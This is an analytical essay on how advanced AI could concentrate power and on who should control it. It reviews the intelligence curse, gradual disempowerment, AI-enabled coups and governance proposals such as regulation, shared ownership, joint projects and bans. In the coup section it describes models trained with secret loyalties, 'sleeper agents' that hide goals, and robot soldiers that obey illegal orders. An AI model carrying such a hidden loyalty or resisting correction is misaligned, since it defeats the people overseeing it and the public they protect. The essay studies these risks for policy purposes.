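In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict that AI will have an effect much like oil's. In their account, if AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, companies would stop hiring, so governments would collect less tax from workers and more from AI companies and the businesses that use AI. Schools and unemployment benefits now partly pay for themselves by producing skilled taxpayers, but they would no longer bring in any money. People without work also couldn't strike if their government cut this spending. Even a government that wished them no harm might cut it, because a government that kept paying might fall behind rivals that spent the money on AI.

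Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. If rich countries' sources of revenue began to look like those of resource states, they would see that as a sign of the curse.

| Country | Source of revenue | Share of government revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 75% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Mining and other extraction | About a third |
| Norway | Oil | About 30% |
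| Average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies | Taxes on companies of all kinds | 11.5% |

The share of revenue a country gets from natural resources is an unreliable warning sign. Norway and Congo get about the same share, yet Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. Drago and Laine credit Norway's strong democracy and capable civil service, which it had before it found oil. They doubt many other countries could do as well.

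Drago and Laine's argument depends most on the assumption that governments invest in people mainly for the return. Elected governments already spend heavily on pensioners, who produce little taxable output, because pensioners vote. Selectorate theory also predicts this, since a leader who needs a large coalition has to spend on the public wherever the money comes from. The intelligence curse would therefore threaten people in dictatorships first, and would reach democracies only if something also reduced the number of people whose support a leader needs.

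Drago and Laine answer that institutions adapt to incentives in the long run. In one of their examples, drawn from research on ancient warfare, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Later, iron let rulers arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine fear that AI will concentrate power and wealth, as bronze did. They also doubt that threats of revolt would work as they did in Oman, because AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could let a government find and defeat rebels early.

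### Losing influence without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from governments' income to the whole of society. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without people. About 60 percent of American economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and buy less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

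Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how many people it ruined.

Attempts to protect one of these systems can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on the government for money, and the government no longer needs their taxes. The companies can also spend part of their profits lobbying against the tax.

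Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this requires anyone to plan it. A company that insists that humans make its decisions loses business to faster rivals, and a government that does the same fears losing a war. Every AI system could do exactly what its owner asked, and most people could still lose influence. In the milder version, people are rich but have little say over the future. In the worst version, they can't afford land or food because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

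The argument depends most on AI replacing people in nearly every role that matters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while a tenth of essential jobs still needed people, those workers could shut down the economy by striking. But they might not use that power to protect anyone else. Selectorate theory implies that a ruler who needs only a small group of workers can pay them very well and neglect everyone else.

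### Taking control without a coup

If AI stays obedient, the people who control it keep their influence while others lose theirs, and they may try to gain more. *Extreme power concentration*, written by Rose Hadshar for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, imagines a company called Apex AI that automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the AI systems that advise the council. By 2035 its executives are powerful enough to take over, but they don't need to, because the advice everyone receives already favours their plans.

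Apex gains power in three steps. Automated research gives it a large lead, the government comes to depend on its systems, and officials and voters lose any independent way to find out what is happening. Deliberately biasing the AI's advice would make the last step easier, but 80,000 Hours notes that the advice might also favour the AI's maker because nobody thought carefully about the training. Executives with ordinary commercial motives could therefore gain much of this power before anyone decided to abuse it.

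Wealth alone might be enough if one company grew much faster than everyone else. Suppose a company accounts for 1 percent of world output and grows by 50 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. It would overtake everyone else combined after about 12 years and account for 99 percent of the total after about 24. 80,000 Hours points out that no company earns even 1 percent today. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, or roughly 0.06 percent of world output. Its revenue has been growing far faster than 50 percent a year, but no company could sustain such rapid growth for long.

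The weakest part of this story is the assumption that the company's lead would last. To outgrow the world, the company would have to keep its technology from rivals for decades while buying land, energy and materials from countries it was about to dominate. Those countries could refuse to sell, or could tax it heavily.

80,000 Hours also considers the possibility that extreme concentration of power would turn out well. A ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture dissidents or censor the press, and AI might make everyone rich. But most people would depend entirely on the ruler's goodwill, and if they lost it, they could not resist through strikes or uprisings. This might continue after the ruler's death, because AI systems could keep carrying out the ruler's wishes.

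### A coup without soldiers

Hadshar also worked with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report describes three ways a few people, or even one person, could seize a government. In selectorate theory's terms, each would reduce the winning coalition almost to nothing.

A company or a state could replace people with AI that is loyal to a single leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival grows. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots may carry out an illegal order. Only the person who gives the order has to want a coup, and most of the others involved could have ordinary motives, such as keeping up with the rival.

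Secret loyalties would require someone to plan ahead. A chief executive who had replaced most of the company's engineers with AI could tell the AI to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the armed forces might eventually buy one of them. The plan would work only if testers missed the loyalty, which is plausible because researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. The US government's lawyers raised a similar worry about opaque models in the Anthropic case.

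A few insiders could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack into an army's robots or plan a more conventional coup. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. This route requires a malicious group whose AI is far better than anything its opponents have.

All three routes require AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, when Forethought published its report. The first two also require governments or armed forces to hand important work over to AI. AI has improved a great deal since the report, but armies still consist mostly of people. Coups have almost never happened in mature democracies, according to 80,000 Hours, so there is little evidence of how large a change would make one likely.

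Unreliable AI would be some protection, because a leader who thought the robots might turn on their commander would hesitate to use them. Progress in alignment would weaken that protection.

### How quickly could AI replace people?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish three stages: inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organizations to adopt them. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, for example, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in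 hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, leaders would still depend on many people who could refuse to cooperate, and legislators would have time to respond. However, their figures on AI use are now old. They come from an August 2024 study, when 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for no more than 3.5 percent of working hours.

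The American military has also moved faster than the history of electricity would suggest. It was using Claude to support operations in Iran within about two years of adopting it. Supporting operations is very different from replacing the people who carry them out, but armed forces that fear a rival may accept risks that a hospital would not.

Slow adoption is a stronger argument against a coup in the next few years than against gradual disempowerment, which could still happen over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction, that control will stay with "people and organizations", is also only partly reassuring, because companies and governments are organizations, and the public may have no more influence over their AI than over AI that controlled itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to increase inequality, as other technologies have.

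### Rivals, open models and chips

A company could not easily use AI to dominate others whose AI was just as good. Several developers are now close together at the frontier, and Moonshot's rapid progress in 2026 suggests that a newcomer can still catch up. Rivals with similar models could look for hidden loyalties in one another's systems or defend a government against hacking. Such close competition makes exclusive access much less likely for now, and it is the best reason to doubt the story of Apex AI.

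But competition does nothing to stop gradual disempowerment or the intelligence curse, because both happen when companies and governments replace people to keep up with one another. Rivalry that prevents a single company from gaining control could also speed up the replacement of workers.

Open-weight models spread capability further, and the best of them trail closed models in cyber capabilities by six or seven months, which is a small gap at the current pace. But if a leading company automated its research and began to progress ten times as fast, then by the time rivals six months behind reached the same point, the leader would have made five years' worth of progress at the old pace.

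Anyone can have a copy of an open-weight model, but it is of limited use without chips to run it on, and those are still scarce. A small country with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could run the same open-weight model as OpenAI. OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, so it could run about 1,700 copies for every one the small country ran. If AI comes to do most work, including most military research, the number of copies may matter as much as the quality of the model.

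Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, about 14 percent each on average, so none is close to a monopoly. But all five are American, so competition among developers protects people better from an ambitious chief executive than from an American president who could bring several companies under government control. Other countries have even less protection, because their laws don't apply to most of the world's AI computing power.

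### Would courts and elections still work?

People who hold power now, including voters and journalists, have strong reasons to stop anyone else from taking it, and 2026 showed that they still can. Judge Lin ruled against the Trump administration in the Anthropic case, and voters gave the opposition control of Congress despite the AI industry's spending.

But these institutions are slow, and the Anthropic case was still unresolved after eight months. If AI's capabilities were doubling every few months, a leader could gain a decisive advantage before a court ruled or an election was held.

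Courts and elections also depend on the people whom AI might replace. Judges can't enforce their own rulings, so a ruling against the president matters only if officials carry it out. An election removes a president only if officials count the votes honestly and the armed forces then obey the winner. AI officials and soldiers that put the president's orders first would not do these things if the president ordered otherwise, unless their makers had trained them to refuse illegal orders. Judges and voters could therefore stop a government from buying such systems much more easily than they could stop a leader who already has them.

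## Who should control advanced AI if companies and states both have these incentives?

Whoever controls advanced AI will have interests of their own, and so will the officials, auditors and shareholders meant to oversee them. We can compare the main proposals by asking whose incentives each one relies on, how someone could capture it, and what happens if it fails.

### Private companies under public regulation

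In the most familiar arrangement, private companies build and control AI but must follow public rules. Independent auditors inspect their work, and a regulator can fine a company or stop a release. Recent American state laws are a mild version of this. The arrangement relies on officials who want to protect the public, or who at least fear being blamed for a disaster.

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that governments have narrow incentives too. Most victims of a global catastrophe would live outside any one country, and it might happen after today's leaders had left office, so those leaders gain little by preventing it. They gain more from weapons that frighten rivals and from favours to well-organized groups. Governments restricted civilian nuclear power but raced each other to build nuclear bombs. Tabarrok expects them to treat AI the same way, tightly limiting useful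 products but placing few limits on military use.

Good laws can also have bad effects. Environmental campaigners won the National Environmental Policy Act in 1970, which makes American agencies study the effects of projects before approving them. Tabarrok complains that it now holds back solar and wind farms while oil and gas projects get exemptions. But the same movement won the Clean Air Act, which helped get lead out of petrol, so the movement's record is better than this example suggests.

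One reader asked why anyone who distrusts governments for ignoring the long term would trust companies that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners care about the future because it affects what they can sell their property for. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. This explains why owners protect their own property, but not why they would avoid harming other people's, as when a farmer's pesticide drifts onto a neighbour's land. Much of the danger from AI would likewise fall on people who don't own it.

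Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed in the same discussion that regulation often goes badly, but compared it to operating on a patient who would probably die otherwise. His minimal proposal is to make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody can develop AGI in secret. Tabarrok's argument is weaker against this rule than against one that lets officials decide which models to approve, because a simple duty to disclose gives officials few favours to hand out. The argument also supports legal limits on what governments do with AI.

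### Licensed private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worries that many groups besides AI companies would lobby a single AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors and teachers could ask it to protect them from competition, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's advice. Ball would prefer several competing private regulators.

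The idea comes largely from *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In their plan, a government sets a target and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each AI company must hire one. The regulators all have to meet the target but compete on cost and efficiency, which should encourage them to invent better ways of inspecting AI. For example, a government might demand high confidence that no model would help terrorists make biological weapons. An expert group would license firms to test for this, and every frontier developer would have to pay one of them. Countries wouldn't need to agree on a common standard, because a company could hire a regulator that several countries had licensed.

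Ball's version is voluntary. Developers that join are protected from lawsuits over harm that other people do with their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball points out that the victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company either.

The obvious objection is that companies would choose and pay the people who regulate them. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite two cautionary examples. Credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight, gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the American aviation regulator relied on Boeing to do much of its own safety checking and had too little money to supervise it properly.

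Under both plans, the government could revoke a bad regulator's licence. Under Ball's plan, every company that used the regulator would then lose its legal protection, so careful companies would have a reason to avoid a lax one. This threat would work better in an industry with hundreds of companies. If all five leading American developers hired the same lenient regulator, a government that depended on them might not dare to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose them all to lawsuits at once.

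Ball's plan would also remove an existing restraint, the threat of lawsuits. In the earlier example of a model that helps fraudsters, lawsuits made the company pay $20 million of the $300 million in harm. Under Ball's plan it might pay nothing, and the victims would depend entirely on the private regulator. Ball suggests lawmakers could limit the protection from lawsuits to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

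### Widely held shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests keeping AI companies private but spreading their ownership around the world. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments could buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Even a rival such as China could invest, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them.

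The plan relies on investors' wish to protect their property. Rich and powerful people who owned shares would oppose nationalization, and a rival state with a stake in the winner would have less reason to race or to sabotage it. Bostrom also suggests ways to make the host's promise harder to break. For example, data centres might run only while enough countries kept sending coded approvals. Two-thirds of those countries could then shut the centres down, but no single country could.

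Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States owned the project and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient would be 0.96, because 95.8 percent of the world's people would own nothing.

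But ownership would have to be far more equal than it is now for shareholders to want what the public wants. The release in the fraud example gains the company $80 million and costs its victims $280 million. If everyone in the world owned an equal share of the company and bore an equal share of the harm, everyone would lose from the release and vote against it. But if the richest 1 percent owned half the shares and suffered 1 percent of the harm, they would together gain $40 million and lose $2.8 million, so they would vote for it. The richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth, according to figures Bostrom cites. Shares are probably even more concentrated.

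Shareholders may not get to decide. At Anthropic, for instance, the founders can outvote all other shareholders on general matters. Shareholders who would resist nationalization to protect their investment might also resist an expensive safety rule. Bostrom replies that we should compare his plan with realistic alternatives, such as a closely held company or a project run by one state, which would give most of the world even less. That is a fair reason to prefer open investment to those two, but the public would still need protection from the shareholders.

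### Public ownership

A government could buy or nationalize the leading developer, or build its own laboratory. Supporters of public ownership argue that it would put AI under elected leaders, who answer to every citizen, instead of company directors, who answer mainly to investors. A public owner could also hold back a dangerous model without worrying about a share price, and could spend the profits on public services, as Norway does with its oil money.

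This relies on voters being able to see what the project is doing and remove the people in charge, and secrecy could prevent both. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Public ownership would also remove a check that worked in 2026, when Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon two uses of its model, because a government laboratory would have found it much harder to refuse.

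Public owners don't necessarily follow safety rules better than private ones. In a 2016 study, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how public and private facilities complied with American clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones were more likely to break the rules and less likely to be penalized, which suggests that government bodies find it hard to punish one another.

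Supporters of public ownership can reply that the body that runs the AI should not also regulate it. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted the nuclear industry and regulated it. A more modest form of public ownership, a public laboratory working alongside private ones, would avoid some of the danger. It could give officials and academics the expertise and computing power to check companies' claims without giving the government a monopoly.

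### A joint international project

Several countries could develop advanced AI together. Some people take CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model. Others prefer Intelsat, a treaty organization that built a global satellite network and gave its member countries votes largely in proportion to their investment and use. Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal is a single United Nations project that would be the only place where anyone could do AGI research. A diverse group of countries would vote on each major training run.

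A joint project would address the commitment problem that can lead states to war. If the United States and China had equal access to the same AI, neither would have to trust the other's promise not to exploit a lead. The project depends on each government fearing the other's AI more than it wants its own.

The country that hosted the data centres could seize them once the AI became powerful enough. Sharing the power to shut them down, as Bostrom proposes, might deter this. Bostrom also doubts that an organization with staff from around the world could keep its models safe from theft, or that it would develop AI as quickly as a company. And a joint project doesn't stop anyone from running a separate one. For example, the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by setting up its own network, Intersputnik.

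Supporters can reply that speed would matter less if the members agreed to shut down their own projects. Bostrom thinks such an agreement is unlikely for now, and adds that if it became possible, countries might accept his plan too. But a government may find it easier to give up its own project for one it partly runs than for shares in an American company.

### Open weights for everyone

If developers published the weights of their best models, no company or government could withdraw them from the public. This appeals to people who distrust every controller. But this approach depends on companies continuing to publish, which they can stop doing when it no longer suits them, and it gives most power to whoever owns the most chips.

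Open release also removes the protection a controller can provide. Anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, and nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes openly releasing very powerful AI as a plan to "hope for the best".

Ball replies that open models help competition and science. In 2025 he judged that even at the frontier their benefits probably outweighed the risks they added, though he accepted that this could change. Delaying open release might preserve much of the benefit. If developers published each model openly a year after its first release, governments and companies would have that year to prepare defences, and the public would still get a model that nobody could take away.

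### Not building it

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that nobody should control AGI or superintelligence because nobody should build either, at least for now. He believes no existing institution could host such a project without inviting an attack, because rivals would be in danger whether or not the developers could control the AI.

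Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes to enforce this mainly through chips. No one could use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to produce a model, or run one faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. Chips could contain hardware that reports their location, lets them connect only to approved chips and disables them unless someone keeps renewing a licence. Only a handful of companies make advanced chips, so inspectors would have few to deal with. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would also be liable for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers had been careful, and some executives could face criminal charges.

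The limit on training would already matter, because the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 17 days at 40 percent of their top speed. Aguirre acknowledges that the limits would be harder to maintain as chips improved, and might have to be lowered as programmers learned to do more with less computing.

Whoever could switch off the world's AI chips would also have enormous power. Ball warns that controls built into chips could become a back door for government surveillance, and would encourage China to develop chips without them. Aguirre answers that the hardware would only need to report how much computing a chip did, with no access to anyone's data, and that outsiders could inspect the software. His answer addresses the surveillance concern better than the concern about who could switch the chips off. The United States and China would also have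 to decide that superintelligence was too dangerous for either of them to build, and each would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it could lead to more deaths. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, Matthew Barnett noted that about 0.7 percent of people die each year. Even on the extreme assumption that AI would save them all, he reasoned, a one-year pause would benefit people alive today if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points, but not if it cut it by less. Kokotajlo thought a pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10 percent and doubted that any measure could reduce it that much. Aguirre would limit the losses from waiting by allowing many other kinds of AI. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* presents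 this as a way to keep most of the benefits.

### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Whose incentives it relies on | Who could capture it | What happens if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public regulation | Officials who fear blame | Companies that supply information and jobs | Companies carry on, and the public feels safer than it is |
| Private regulators | Regulators who fear losing their licence | Companies that choose and pay them | Lax testing goes unnoticed, and victims may be unable to sue |
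| Widely held shares | Investors protecting their property | Founders and the largest shareholders | Profits spread, but harmful decisions continue |
| Public ownership | Leaders who need votes | The current leader or the security services | One leader controls both the army and the AI |
| Joint project | Governments that fear one another | The host country | The host seizes the AI, or members leave and race |
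| Open weights | Companies that gain by publishing | Owners of the most chips | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Not building | Leaders who fear a shared disaster | Governments that exempt themselves | A secret project gets ahead with no rivals |

Some of these failures would be much easier to reverse than others. A court, a journalist or a new government can still intervene if a regulator becomes too friendly with companies, but there may be nobody left who can intervene if a president gains sole control of the most capable AI. This is a reason to keep several developers and several bodies that can refuse them.

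But several developers will race, which makes it more likely that someone releases AI that nobody can control. For this reason, Bostrom leaves open whether one company or many would be safer. People who mainly fear losing control of AI should lean towards a single project or a ban, and those who mainly fear dictatorship towards several developers under regulation. A limit on the largest training runs could address both fears if it applied to governments too and let several developers continue below it.

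### Rules written into the models

Any of these arrangements could include rules built into the AI. A developer writes down how a model should behave, then trains it to comply. A model that refused to help anyone seize power unlawfully could help stop a coup, as Soviet special forces did in 1991 by refusing to take part.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists a few things Claude must never do, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such requests as a soldier might refuse an order, even if they come from Anthropic itself. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining it by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check them, and whether they are acting openly.

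OpenAI's Model Spec has relied more on judgement since the company reorganized it in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Judgement would matter in a coup because many of the orders, such as moving troops or cutting off a broadcaster, would look routine. But a model with room for judgement might also wrongly refuse a lawful government during a real emergency.

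In China, the state writes some of the rules for AI models. Hadfield and Clark describe a standard under which a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. Chinese regulations also require AI services to follow "core socialist values". Training that could stop a model from helping with a coup can therefore also stop it from helping citizens criticize their rulers.

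Whoever trains a model can rewrite its rules, and governments can press for changes, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Anthropic can revise Claude's constitution, which doesn't fully cover some of its specialized models, and OpenAI sets the boundaries in its own Model Spec. An executive planning a coup would presumably change the rule against coups first. Developers could try to build a model that resisted such changes, but then they couldn't correct its mistakes. As a compromise, Anthropic allows Claude to refuse to take part in something wrong but not to sabotage attempts to retrain it.

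A rule is still useful if changing it takes many people and attracts attention. A law could require developers to publish the rules for every model, including those they sell to armies, and auditors could test whether the models follow them. A company could let outside directors veto changes. None of these measures would help with harm from permitted uses, such as a company replacing its workers, a limitation that Aguirre stresses.

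### Which defences against capture work?

Regulators and auditors will be under pressure whichever arrangement governments choose. Article 5.3 of the international tobacco treaty is meant to protect policy from industry influence. Its guidelines, adopted in 2008, advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, to make those meetings public and to refuse partnerships. Countries have applied this advice unevenly, and its effect is hard to measure because governments determined to reduce smoking are the most likely to keep the industry out.

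Health officials can avoid cigarette companies because they need little from them. AI regulators can't avoid developers in the same way, because they need to know what developers have built, but they could publish a record of every meeting with them.

Limits on moving between regulator and industry address a better-documented problem. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, generally enforced the law harder if they later joined firms that defended the accused, perhaps to show off their skill. A long ban could also keep AI specialists out of government, because most would expect to return to industry. A ban of a year or two on working for a company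 they had regulated would deter fewer of them, though these studies don't show how well such bans work.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The results suggest changing both plans for private regulators of AI so that companies still pay for their regulators, but through a common fund, and the government assigns the regulators.

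Disclosure works less well if people can't act on what they learn. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to reveal their interest, they exaggerated even more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough. Knowing who funded a study may therefore not be enough to protect officials from bias in it.

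Making researchers commit in advance to what they will measure may do more. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large trials of heart treatments funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, once researchers had to register their measures, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed over those years, but AI developers could similarly register their safety tests and pass marks before training a model, which would make it harder to change the pass marks later.

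Employees can reveal what a company hides from its auditors. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where the law often pays people who report fraud against the government, and 14 percent in other industries. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or had their duties changed. These findings suggest that money encourages people to speak and that they need protection when they do. California's law on frontier AI protects some whistleblowers but doesn't pay them a share of any penalty.

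Employees who speak out need protection because companies can penalize them. Until a public outcry in May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company.

### Where governments stand

Britain is making the most prominent attempt at an international agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported in September that Burnham wanted governments rather than technology companies to make the biggest decisions about AI.

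*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

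Burnham announced the plan on November 30, the day after the government's AI Security Institute wrote to him about the dangers. In the letter, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the institute said there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. The institute gives Britain some expertise of its own, and Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries. He has also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

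An agreement will be hard to reach. According to Enikos, a Greek news site summarizing a Politico report, Burnham has to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. In July 2025 China proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. In September an American official told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. Each government may suspect the other of wanting rules that suit its own companies.

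Even a successful compact might not bind anyone, because the G20 has no power to enforce its agreements. Britain could pass its own law first, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing one, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting avoids putting British companies under rules that foreign companies don't face, but it also lets any government that prefers weak rules delay Britain's law.

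The four guardrails are mostly about developers, and none explicitly limits what a government may do with AI that obeys it. Existing laws have the same gap. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. These exemptions cover the uses that would matter most to a leader who wanted to stay in power, though governments have good reasons to keep some of this work secret.

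The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards could narrow this gap if they let independent experts with security clearance inspect the AI that governments themselves use.
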